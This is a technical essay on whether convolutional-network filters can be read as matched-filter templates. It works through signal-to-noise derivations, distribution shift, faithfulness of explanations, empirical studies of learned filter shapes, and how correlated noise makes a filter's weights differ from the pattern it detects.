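# Reading convolutional filters as templates, and whether the reading holds under distribution shift

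## Convolutional filters, distribution shift and what it means to read a filter

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for images, sound and other data arranged on a grid. Its characteristic part is the filter (or kernel), a small array of numbers called weights. The network slides each filter across its input and computes one number per position, which is high where the input under the filter matches the weights. Training sets the weights from examples, so the network's builders do not know in advance what a given filter will detect.

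Some filters in the first layer of an image classifier show a light bar next to a dark one, and researchers tend to call such a filter an edge detector. They are treating it as a template, meaning a copy of a pattern that the network compares with each patch of the input. This reading is useful if it holds, because someone can then inspect the weights and predict what the network will do with pictures it has never processed. It is less clear how far the reading holds, especially for pictures that differ in kind from the training set, such as tissue slides from another hospital or photographs from another camera.

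### What a convolutional layer computes

For a one-dimensional signal $x$ and a filter $w$ with $M$ weights, the output at position $n$ is

$$y(n) = b + \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} w(m)\,x(n+m).$$

The sum is an inner product, computed by multiplying each weight by the input value beneath it and adding the results. The constant $b$, the bias, also comes from training. Kundu and Kondor (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, describe the operation as pattern matching. The layer takes the inner product of the filter with the patch of input around a position, then passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The usual function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

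Strictly speaking, the formula is a cross-correlation, since mathematical convolution flips the filter end to end before sliding it. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, note that the two are interchangeable when the weights are learned, because training can produce the flipped array just as easily. Cross-correlation is convenient for reading the weights because the stored array has the same orientation as the input it multiplies.

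For example, suppose a signal has eight values, with an isolated spike followed by a plateau. A filter with weights (−1, 2, −1) and a bias of −1 fits in six positions along it.

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 |
| Inner products | −3, 6, −3, −2, 2, 0 |
| After adding the bias | −4, 5, −4, −3, 1, −1 |
| After ReLU | 0, 5, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| After max-pooling in threes | 5, 1 |

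The 6 in the second row is (−1)(0) + (2)(3) + (−1)(0), with the filter centred on the spike. Max-pooling, in the last row, keeps only the largest value in each window, which shortens the output. If the spike moves one place to the right, the 5 does too. Kundu and Kondor call this property equivariance to translation, and it is why a filter that responds to a feature in one part of an image responds to it in every part. The pooled output stays at 5, 1 because the peak is still inside the same window, but one more step would move it into the next window.

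Real inputs have several channels, such as the red, green and blue of a photograph, and real layers have many filters. Each filter has one slice of weights per input channel. The layer moves each slice across its own channel and adds the results to get one output channel. From here on, a unit means an output channel or output neuron whose response someone wants to explain.

A filter's dimensions affect whether a person can view it as a picture. *Convolutional Neural Networks Demystified* (Stanković and Mandic, 2021) gives the dimensions of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 weights in three colour channels, and one can print each filter as a small colour picture. A filter in the third layer can't be printed this way because it is 3 × 3 but 256 channels deep, and its weights multiply the outputs of other units. ReLU also sets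 different units to zero for different inputs, so the template that a deep unit in effect applies to the pixels changes from one image to the next.

### Three claims about a filter

Stanković and Mandic base their tutorial on the matched filter, the linear filter that gives the highest signal-to-noise ratio for a known signal in noise of known covariance. They write that a convolutional filter can recognise "precisely one feature that is matched to its form". This statement combines claims about the filter's appearance, its responses to familiar data and its responses to all other data, and each claim needs its own evidence.

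The claim about appearance is that a filter's weights look like what it detects. We can check this by looking at the weights, at least in the first layer, but the resemblance implies little about the filter's behaviour. If we change the bias of the spike filter above from −1 to −10, its output on the example signal becomes zero everywhere, although its three weights stay the same. The weights also resemble the spike only loosely, since the filter has negative flanks and the spike doesn't. The flanks make the inner product zero on flat stretches of signal.

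Whether the unit responds to a particular pattern on familiar data depends on the weights, the bias and the data together. One can check this by running the unit on held-out examples from the same source as the training set and recording when it responds. Suppose someone does this for the spike filter and concludes that a response above 2 means an isolated spike. At the left edge of a plateau of height $h$, the unit's response is $h - 1$, so the rule works as long as no plateau rises above 3. If none did in the recordings, the rule will have made no errors on them.

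Neither inspection nor the perfect record shows whether the unit will keep behaving this way on new data. If a new recording device doubles every value, the pooled outputs become 11 and 3, and the rule reports a spike where there is only a plateau. An inner product grows with the strength of the input as well as with its similarity to the weights, and the two never varied separately in the original recordings.

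### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions of the training data and the test data. Data can shift in several ways, and each tests a description of a filter differently.

A change in noise or image quality can alter the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ without altering the distribution of labels given inputs $P(Y \mid X)$, because the content of the picture, and hence its correct label, stays the same. The standard example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made in 2019 by adding noise, blur and similar corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Whether blur counts as a shift depends on what the network trained on. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found images much like the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a training set gathered from the web, and argued that ImageNet-C is mostly familiar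 to networks trained at that scale. They built six artificial distortions, such as a mosaic that replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, their distorted images are about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

A change of site or camera alters many things at once, and nobody designs it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten datasets with such shifts. One of them, Camelyon17, consists of small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. A standard network reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the hospitals in its training set and 70.3% on patches from a new hospital. Earlier work on similar data suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals. The problem persists in newer networks.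 *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten large pretrained pathology models, not necessarily convolutional ones, and found that their robustness to such differences varies widely. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) recounts that, for all but one of the ten, the medical centre a slide came from could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy.

The third kind of change is in the correlation between a feature and the label. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example using drawings of simple shapes. In the training set every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, while in the test set all colours occur equally often with all shapes. The correlation between colour and shape is spurious because it holds in the training data but not in the test data.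 A network could classify the whole training set correctly using only filters for colour. On the test set those filters would respond to red, yellow and blue as before, but the network's classifications would be about as accurate as guessing.

Outside the laboratory, these changes occur together. In iWildCam, another of the ten datasets, wildlife photographs from a new camera have different backgrounds, lighting and a different mix of animals. Koh and colleagues used a score that gives rare species the same weight as common ones, and it fell from 47.0 to 31.0 on cameras outside the training set. That drop alone does not show which of the changes caused it.

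### Faithfulness on a stated set of inputs

An explanation of a unit or a network is faithful to the extent that it predicts what the network does. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, where explanations must "accurately reflect the computations the model actually uses". We can directly measure only how well an explanation predicts, and we can do so only on particular inputs.

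One such measure makes the dependence explicit. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trains a simple model $g$ to imitate a network $f$ and scores the imitation by

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\big)}.$$

A score of 1 means that $g$ imitates the network perfectly, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than always guessing the network's average output. The expectation and the variance are both taken over a distribution of inputs $x$, so the same $f$ and $g$ can score differently on a different distribution. Calling an explanation faithful therefore makes little sense without specifying the inputs. The formula doesn't use the correct labels, so an explanation can be entirely faithful to a network that gives wrong answers.

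### What a shift changes

Unless someone retrains or adapts a trained network, its weights stay fixed and it computes the same function after a distribution shift as before. The shift changes the inputs, which now fall in regions where nobody has compared the description of the filter with its responses. The rule about spikes was already false for plateaus higher than 3 before the new recording device came into use, but the earlier data contained no such plateaus to reveal the error.

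Lim and colleagues work out a version of this for language models. They study explainers that break a layer's activations (the numbers $h$ that the layer outputs) into a dictionary of directions learned from familiar data. The model stays fixed throughout. They summarise the activations by the matrix $M = \mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$, whose leading $r$ eigenvectors span the directions in which the activations are largest, and prove that between familiar and new data this span moves by at most

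$$\frac{2}{\gamma}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}} - M_{\text{familiar}} \rVert_F ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the gap between the $r$-th and the next eigenvalue of the familiar matrix. A dictionary fitted to the old span misses whatever part of the new activations lies outside it. The result is an upper bound: a change in $M$ that is small compared with $\gamma$ guarantees that the span stays close to where it was, while a large change allows a large movement without forcing one. A shift in the data is thus a reason to check an explanation again, and does not by itself show that the explanation has failed.

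A fall in accuracy, a change in a unit's responses and a failure of the explanation are therefore three different events. Suppose a later layer of the toy network decides which half of the signal holds the spike by comparing the two pooled numbers. With the doubled recording, 11 against 3 gives the same correct answer as 5 against 1. The responses have changed and the rule about spikes has failed, but accuracy has not changed. Now suppose that spikes in the training recordings came from heartbeats and those in the new recordings come from a loose cable. The unit responds as it did before and the rule still describes it accurately, but a network that uses its output to count heartbeats is now wrong.

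In practice, a pathology model's responses can change even though its weights stay fixed. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, start from the observation that a different scanner changes how such a model represents the same piece of tissue. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study of identical slides on different scanners. In that study, the models' calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) shifted with the scanner, but monitoring only their ability to rank positive cases above negative ones would have missed the change because it stayed largely stable.

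Koh and colleagues point out that accuracy can also fall because the new data are harder, not because they are unfamiliar. In their dataset of wheat fields, the heads of wheat grow more densely in some regions than in others, and dense heads are difficult to count even for a network trained on them. To separate the two effects, they also trained a network on a mixture that included the test regions. It scored 63.3% there, against 49.6% for the network without such training, so most of that gap is due to the shift. The Camelyon17 figures above lack this control, so part of that fall could reflect harder images from the new hospital. Koh and colleagues also list real shifts that caused no appreciable drop in accuracy, including new locations in object recognition for self-driving cars.

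A small experiment by Eshbaugh on house prices shows most clearly that a network's accuracy and the quality of its explanation can change independently. He trained a network with one hidden layer on districts in the middle 80% of the income range, trained a linear model to imitate it, and tested both on the poorest and richest tenths. In the poorest tenth, the network's error rose only from 0.519 to 0.548, but the imitation score fell from about 0.65 to 0.289. In the richest tenth, the error rose to 0.927, but the imitation score stayed near 0.65. In both groups, accuracy was a misleading guide to whether the explanation still held. However, the network is tiny and not convolutional, and the imitation score divides by the variance of the network's output, so it can fall merely because the outputs within one income band are close together.

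## The claim that a trained filter is a matched filter

Engineers have long used matched filters in radar, sonar and communications, where they know the shape of the signal in advance. In white noise, the best linear detector for such a signal takes the inner product of the input with a copy of the signal. A convolutional layer also computes inner products, but concluding that training stores a copy of whatever the network detects requires further premises, several of which are doubtful.

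### The best filter for a known signal in white noise

Suppose a patch of input $x$ contains a known signal $s$ plus noise $v$, so that $x = s + v$. The noise is white, meaning that it averages zero, has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every position, and has no correlation between positions. A filter $w$ then gives the output

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot s + w \cdot v.$$

The signal contributes the first term and the noise contributes the second, whose variance is $\sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

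$$\mathrm{SNR}(w) = \frac{(w \cdot s)^2}{\sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2} \le \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2 \lVert s \rVert^2}{\sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert s \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, with equality only when $w$ is a multiple of $s$. So the best filter is the signal itself, up to a scaling factor that affects signal and noise alike. The signal's energy, $\lVert s \rVert^2$, limits how well any linear filter can do.

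For a signal $s$ in noise with any covariance matrix $R$, *Widely Linear Matched Filter* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the best weights as $w \propto R^{-1}s$. These weights are proportional to $s$ when the noise is white, but they can look quite different from the signal when the noise is correlated. The solution depends on the noise only through its covariance, so the noise need not be Gaussian.

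The spike filter (−1, 2, −1) shows how much the assumption about noise matters. For a spike (0, 3, 0) in white noise of variance 1, the filter's signal-to-noise ratio is 36/6 = 6, while the plain filter (0, 1, 0) reaches 9. The −1 weights only add noise here, though they were useful in the earlier example for cancelling plateaus, which aren't white noise.

### Choosing among several signals

A detector that has to distinguish several known signals can use a bank of matched filters, one for each signal, and pick the filter with the largest output. Stanković and Mandic note that this rule assumes signals of equal energy. One can see why by asking which signal $s_k$ lies closest to the input:

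$$\lVert x - s_k \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot s_k + \lVert s_k \rVert^2.$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every $k$, so the closest signal is the one that maximises $x \cdot s_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_k \rVert^2$. If all the signals have the same energy, the last term does not affect the choice. Otherwise each filter needs a bias of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert s_k \rVert^2$.

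Suppose the templates are a spike (0, 2, 0) and a plateau (3, 3, 3). When the input is exactly the spike, the spike template gives 4 and the plateau template gives 6, so choosing the larger output gives the wrong answer. Adding the biases, −2 and −13.5, changes the outputs to 2 and −7.5, and the larger output is then the right one. A convolutional layer has biases and could in principle learn this correction, but someone who looks only at the weights would miss it.

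### The argument about convolutional networks

Stanković and Mandic also co-wrote a companion tutorial on images, *Demystifying CNNs for Images by Matched Filters* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Both tutorials begin with the theorem that sliding a copy of a feature along a signal is the best way to find it in noise. They then point out that a convolutional layer performs the same computation with its weights in place of the copy, so a layer with $K$ filters is a bank of $K$ matched filters. Li and colleagues extend the comparison to the rest of the network. Max-pooling keeps the best match over all positions, and choosing the largest final output selects the best-matching class. On this account, training adapts the templates to the data.

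The statement about the form of the computation is true of any weights, so it doesn't show what training has found. Stanković and Mandic start training from random weights, and their network already slides its filters and takes inner products before the first update. In white noise, every non-zero filter is the matched filter for a pattern identical to its own weights.

The template reading depends on a stronger claim, that training makes a filter's weights a copy of some signal in the data. Testing this claim requires comparing trained filters with signals the experimenter knows independently, which is possible in some scientific detectors.

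### What the experiments trained and found

Stanković and Mandic trained small networks on artificial signals of eight samples. Each signal contained either a triangle, (−0.5, 1, −0.5), or a rectangle, (1, 1, 1), at a random position, with small distortions of the shape and background noise. The simplest network had four filters of three weights and one fully connected layer, which combines the filter outputs. After ten passes through 200 training signals, it classified all 100 new signals correctly. A network with five filters, pooling and two fully connected layers also made no errors on 100 new signals.

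The perfect scores show that these networks can solve the task, but not that their filters became a triangle and a rectangle. The paper plots the weights of the fully connected layer and never compares the trained filters with the two shapes. A bank of matched filters would need only two filters for this task. The networks had between three and five, so the others must be duplicates or serve some other purpose.

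Li and colleagues set the templates by hand before training. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave a network ten filters, each the average of all training images of one digit. The filters were as large as the images, 20 × 20 pixels, so they could not slide across them, and the network was close to an ordinary linear classifier. Without training, it classified 57% of the test images correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Training raised the accuracy to 90%, compared with 89% for training from random weights.

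The 57% shows that average digits are useful templates, but the other 33 percentage points came from moving the weights away from those averages. The randomly initialised network, which never contained the averages, did almost as well. Li and colleagues show pictures of both sets of trained filters but don't measure how closely the filters resemble the digits or each other. In a two-layer network with smaller filters, starting from average local patches gave a larger advantage over a random start. Templates are therefore a good starting point for training, which is a weaker claim than that trained filters are templates.

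Most of the untrained network's errors involved the digit 8. Li and colleagues suspect that the template for 8 correlates strongly with the other digits, contrary to the assumption of independent noise. Unequal template energies might also have contributed, since an average digit with more ink gives a larger inner product with almost any image, and the paper describes no correction for this.

### Signals that vary and noise that isn't white

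The theorem concerns one known signal, but a class of images contains many, so Li and colleagues treat each handwritten digit as a noisy copy of the average digit. This is reasonable when the variants overlap heavily, but it fails for edges, which may run from light to dark, (1, 0, −1), or from dark to light, (−1, 0, 1). The average of these two is (0, 0, 0), a filter that responds to nothing. A network can detect both kinds of edge with two filters and a later layer that responds to either one, but neither filter is a template for edges in general.

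The variation is also correlated between pixels, so it isn't white. When someone writes a stroke further to the left, neighbouring pixels change together. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also tend to have similar values, so the background behind an object is correlated too. By the theorem, the best filter then has weights $R^{-1}s$ and is no longer a copy of the signal $s$.

### What training rewards

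A classifier's training rewards correct labels, and no part of it directly rewards a filter for having a high signal-to-noise ratio. Stanković and Mandic work out how the labels affect a filter. Let $\delta(n)$ be the rate at which the network's error changes with the filter's output at position $n$. The gradient for weight $m$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w(m)} = \sum_n \delta(n)\,x(n+m).$$

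The right-hand side is a weighted sum of input patches. With plain gradient descent, a trained first-layer filter therefore equals its random starting point plus a weighted sum of patches from the training data. This partly supports the template reading, because it explains why a filter might resemble pieces of its training images. But $\delta(n)$ can be positive or negative, so training adds some patches and subtracts others.

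Suppose a single filter has to separate the triangle from the rectangle when their position is known and the noise is white. The gap between its responses to the two shapes is $w \cdot (s_1 - s_2)$, so the Cauchy-Schwarz argument applies with $s_1 - s_2$ in place of the signal. The last column of the table gives the gap divided by $\lVert w \rVert$, which measures how well the filter separates the shapes in noise of variance 1.

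| Filter | Response to triangle | Response to rectangle | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.22 |
| Rectangle (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1.73 |
| Difference (−1.5, 0, −1.5) | 1.5 | −3 | 2.12 |

The best filter has a zero in the middle, where the triangle peaks. Both shapes have the value 1 there, so the middle sample doesn't help to tell them apart. Someone who read this filter as a template would conclude that the network detects two dips with nothing between them, a shape that never occurs in the data. This happens even though both signals are known exactly and the noise is white.

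### What later layers can undo

A network's later layers can compensate for almost any choice of filters in the first layer. For example, the filters (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) each copy one sample of the patch. If the next layer multiplies their outputs by −0.5, 1 and −0.5 and adds the results, it computes the patch's inner product with the triangle. ReLU would remove any negative samples, but three more filters with the opposite signs can carry those. The network can therefore detect the triangle exactly even though none of its first-layer filters looks like one.

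The same construction works with any three linearly independent filters, because their outputs together determine the whole patch. High accuracy therefore does little to constrain what the filters look like. Training may still produce some filters more often than others, but finding out which ones requires examining trained networks.

### Shapes that may come from the architecture

First-layer filters in image networks often look like edges or stripes. The usual explanation is that photographs are full of edges at various angles and scales, so filters come to match them. *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters* (Hadji and Wildes, 2020) derives the same shapes from the convolution operation, without reference to images.

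Their derivation starts from a wave $e^{iux}$, where $u$ is the frequency. Convolving it with any filter $h$ gives

$$\int e^{iu(x-a)}\,h(a)\,da = e^{iux}\int e^{-iua}\,h(a)\,da.$$

The integral on the right doesn't depend on $x$, so the output is the same wave multiplied by a constant. Waves are therefore the eigenfunctions of convolution, the inputs whose shape it leaves unchanged. They extend over the whole signal but a filter covers only a small region, so Hadji and Wildes multiply the wave by a window $g(x)$ that fades with distance from the centre. In two dimensions, $g(x)\,e^{iu \cdot x}$ is an oriented bandpass filter, a small patch of stripes that responds most to stripes of similar width and direction. With a Gaussian window it is close to the Gabor filter, a standard tool for analysing images.

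They argue that training drives a network towards filters that can represent as many inputs as possible, and that these localised waves do so for any data. If so, filters at every layer should be oriented and bandpass. To check, they fitted the formula to all the convolutional filters of AlexNet and two other image classifiers. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in later ones. For comparison, corrupting an ideal filter with about 6% noise produced an error of 0.04.

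The step from eigenfunctions to training is weaker than the mathematics before it. The copying filters (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) can also represent any input, and they aren't waves. So the derivation shows that localised waves are a natural choice, but not that gradient descent must produce them. The fitting errors are also hard to compare between layers, because they shrink when all the weights are small. Hadji and Wildes do have some support from a 1986 study by Linsker, in which oriented filters developed in a network that received only random noise. However, Linsker used a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, while modern networks use gradient descent. Hadji and Wildes did not repeat the experiment with a modern network.

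If their account is even partly right, an edge-like filter is poor evidence about the training images, because a network trained on data without edges might also contain one. The filter will still respond to edges.

Architecture can also affect filters in less useful ways. Convolution arithmetic is how input size, filter size, padding (zeros added around the input) and stride (the step between filter positions) fit together. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021), in *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, report that some architectural choices behind this arithmetic create artefacts in a layer's outputs, which can reduce accuracy and robustness. They also provide tools for analysing how these artefacts affect the learned weights.

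For example, suppose an input of eight samples has one zero added at each end, and a filter of three weights moves along it in steps of two. The filter fits in four positions. In the leftmost position its first weight multiplies the added zero, but the filter never reaches the zero at the right-hand end. By the gradient formula, the first weight can get a contribution from only three of the four positions, while the last weight can get one from all four. The two weights may therefore train differently even if the data are perfectly symmetric. Someone who read the resulting lopsided filter as a template would look for a lopsided pattern in the images.

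### Filters from different training domains

If filters copied the signals in their training data, networks trained on brain scans, seismic surveys and holiday photographs should have different filters. *CNN Filter DB* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) is the largest comparison. It collects about 1.46 billion 3 × 3 filters from 647 networks trained on 71 datasets, and groups the datasets into 16 visual categories.

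They divided each filter by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape mattered, and then used principal component analysis to describe the shapes. This method finds a small set of basic patterns and expresses each filter as a mixture of them. For two groups of filters, they compared how often each amount of pattern $i$ occurs, giving distributions $P_i$ and $Q_i$, and combined the differences into

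$$D = \sum_i a_i\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\Vert\, Q_i) + \mathrm{KL}(Q_i \,\Vert\, P_i)\big].$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and $a_i$ is the share of the variation that pattern $i$ explains. $D$ is zero if two groups have the same mixture of shapes. Retraining one small network from different random starting points gave values below 0.00053, and another architecture gave values up to 0.026.

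Gavrikov and Keuper found that the mixture of shapes depended little on the type of image or the task. Medical images were an exception, but the researchers attributed this mainly to degenerate layers, in which most filters were close to zero. Networks trained on artificial fractals also differed, though less. Among tasks, the clearest outliers were networks trained to distinguish real images from generated ones. The filters in these networks looked almost random. In classifiers, individual models differed most in their first and last layers.

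These results count against the idea that small filters copy signals peculiar to their training domain. However, the collection contains 557 networks trained on natural images and only three trained on MRI scans and four on seismic data. Similarity between tasks is also less surprising because networks for other tasks usually contain a part designed for classification. Pooling the models may also hide differences between them. The shift along the main pattern averaged 0.90 over all pairs of individual models, far more than retraining produced, although Gavrikov and Keuper attribute most shifts to degenerate layers.

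A defender of templates could also reply that $D$ compares slices rather than whole units. The database counts every 3 × 3 slice separately, and a deep unit may have hundreds of them. Two networks could use similar slices in nearly the same proportions but combine them into quite different templates. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about individual slices than about whole units.

### A few recurring shapes

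Depthwise-separable networks, a more recent design, first apply a spatial filter to each channel separately, then combine the channels at each position. Each depthwise filter covers only one channel, so one can view it as a single picture, whatever the layer. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million 5 × 5 filters and as many 7 × 7 filters from such networks, all trained on ImageNet. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, to describe each filter by a single number, and then looked for recurring shapes.

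They found about ten groups of filters. Filters in the most common group have a positive centre and a negative surround, or the reverse, like a two-dimensional version of the spike filter (−1, 2, −1). Others resemble edges or crosses. More than 97% of the filters in ConvNeXt V2, a recent network, fell into these groups, but only 57% did in ConvMixer, another recent network. By contrast, samples of filters from conventional networks appeared to have no structure across their layers. This seems hard to reconcile with the good fits that Hadji and Wildes reported for conventional networks at all depths.

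The shapes also appear in the deepest layers, where one might expect filters that detect eyes or wheels. In the last convolutional layer of ConvNeXt V2, nearly all the recognisable filters are crosses. A handful of shapes cannot by themselves distinguish a thousand classes, so much of the class information must lie in how the network combines its channels.

Babaiee and colleagues also found that some 5 × 5 filters have a solid block in one corner. In each network the block is in the same corner whether its weights are positive or negative, and they suspect that filter size is the cause. When they retrained one of these networks from two random starting points, its layers had similar proportions of each filter shape both times. There is no reason to expect an object in the same corner of every patch, so an architectural cause is plausible here too.

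In another experiment, ConvMixer's filters started training as centre-surround shapes and their derivatives. After 50 passes through the data, the network reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 66.4% from the usual random start. The final proportions of shapes suggested that training had changed the filters little. This was a single run, but it suggests that filters chosen by formula can work at least as well as learned filters.

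Those networks had all trained on ImageNet, so they could not show whether the shapes depend on the training images. The same group extended the study to other domains and datasets. *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025) reports that even deep depthwise filters remain general and do not become specific to the classes in the training data. The workshop version adds that filters from networks trained on other datasets perform well when frozen and reused. This is more direct evidence of generality than similar proportions of shapes, because it tests whether the filters work in a new domain. It doesn't show that a whole network would work there unchanged, since transfer learning normally retrains other layers.

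Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, further reduce the number of shapes to eight. They report that most trained depthwise filters have the form $ax + b$, where $x$ is one of the eight shapes, $a$ scales it and $b$ is added to every weight. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) relates these eight to idealised filters from scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how images look at different levels of blur.

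Two filters related by $ax + b$ can respond differently to the same input. Adding 1 to every weight of (−1, 2, −1) gives (0, 3, 0), so the two have the same shape under this classification. On a plateau of height 2, the original filter gives 0 and the shifted one gives 6, which is also the shifted filter's response to an isolated spike of height 2. One has to know $b$ as well as the shape to predict whether a filter will give 0 on a plateau.

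## Why a filter's weights can differ from the pattern it detects

When noise is correlated, as it usually is in real data, the best filter for a known signal can have large weights where the signal is absent. Someone who reads such weights as a template will misidentify the pattern the filter detects, even if the filter is linear and training has found the best weights.

### The best filter in correlated noise

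Suppose again that the input is $x = s + v$, where the noise $v$ now has covariance matrix $R$. The noise in the output of a filter $w$ has variance $w^\top R w$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is $(w \cdot s)^2 / (w^\top R w)$. A change of variables makes the noise white. With $u = R^{1/2}w$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathrm{SNR}(w) = \frac{(u \cdot R^{-1/2}s)^2}{\lVert u \rVert^2} \le s^\top R^{-1} s.$$

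Equality requires $u$ to be a multiple of $R^{-1/2}s$, which means that $w \propto R^{-1}s$.

Take two inputs and a signal $s = (1, 0)$, which appears only in the first. The noise has variance 1 in each input and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Then

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^{-1}s = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best filter is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second input contains no signal, but its noise $v_2$ is correlated with the noise $v_1$ in the first input. The best linear estimate of $v_1$ is $0.8\,v_2$, and subtracting it reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. This raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 1, for the plain template (1, 0), to 1/0.36 ≈ 2.78.

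The weights alone do not show which signal a filter detects. Any filter $w$ is the best one for the signal $Rw$ in noise of covariance $R$, so the same weights suit different signals in different noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about models in general. Weights that cancel noise when the inputs are correlated would combine separate pieces of information about the target if the inputs were independent.

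### The same filter in different noise

Now suppose the weights stay at (1, −0.8) while the noise correlation changes to $c$. The variance of the output noise becomes $1.64 - 1.6c$, which changes the signal-to-noise ratio as follows.

| Noise correlation | Filter (1, −0.8) | Template (1, 0) | Best filter for that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 1 | 2.78 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0.34 | 1 | 2.78 |

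The filter outperforms the template only when the correlation between the noise in the two inputs is above 0.4. At a correlation of 0, the second input provides no information about the noise in the first, so subtracting it only adds noise. At −0.8, the noise in the two inputs tends to have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other makes the noise reinforce itself.

The template is therefore safer if the correlation may change, but training on data with a correlation of 0.8 gives no reason to prefer it. Checking the inputs one at a time would also not reveal the shift, because each input has the same distribution in all three cases.

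### From weights to pattern

A filter's pattern is how the quantity it extracts shows up in the data. To find it, we can predict the inputs from the filter's output instead of the output from the inputs. Let $\hat y = w \cdot x$ be the output, and write $x = a\hat y + \varepsilon$, where the remainder $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with $\hat y$. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat y$ gives

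$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(x, \hat y)}{\mathrm{var}(\hat y)} = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^\top \Sigma_x w},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the data, signal included. The pattern is therefore the data covariance times the weights, up to scale. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed this conversion in 2014 for brain imaging, and Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, restate it in a general form for filters with several outputs.

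In the example, suppose the signal appears as $+s$ or $-s$ with equal probability. The data covariance is then

$$\Sigma_x = ss^\top + R = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the input covariance matrix by the filter (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), and dividing by the output variance of 1.36 gives the pattern (1, 0). This pattern matches the signal and is zero on the second input, even though the filter has a large weight there.

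Brain researchers use the conversion to find where a signal comes from. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, and explains that a decoder's raw weights can be nonzero for sources with no relevant signal because those sources help cancel correlated noise. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses it to estimate which areas of the cortex contributed to a speech decoder's decisions.

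On the shifted data, the same filter has a different pattern: (0.76, −0.30) when the noise correlation is 0 and (0.67, −0.41) when it is −0.8. The signal is still (1, 0), so neither pattern matches it. The second entry is nonzero because the output now contains noise from the second input. A pattern therefore depends on both the filter and the dataset, so it can't be carried over to new data as the weights can.

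Even on the original data, the pattern equals the signal only if the filter is the best one for that data. The plain template (1, 0), for example, has the pattern (1, 0.4). Its weight on the second input is zero, but its output still contains the noise that the two inputs share. A pattern can therefore have a nonzero value for an input that the filter doesn't use.

### Suppressors

The second input in the example is a suppressor, meaning that it carries no information about the target by itself but helps cancel noise in an input that does. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse the same situation with unequal noise levels in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. If the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $c$, the best weights are proportional to $(1, -c\,\sigma_1/\sigma_2)$. With a correlation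 of 0.8 and twice as much noise in the first input, the suppressor's weight is −1.6 times the weight on the first input, so a large weight is not evidence that an input contains the signal.

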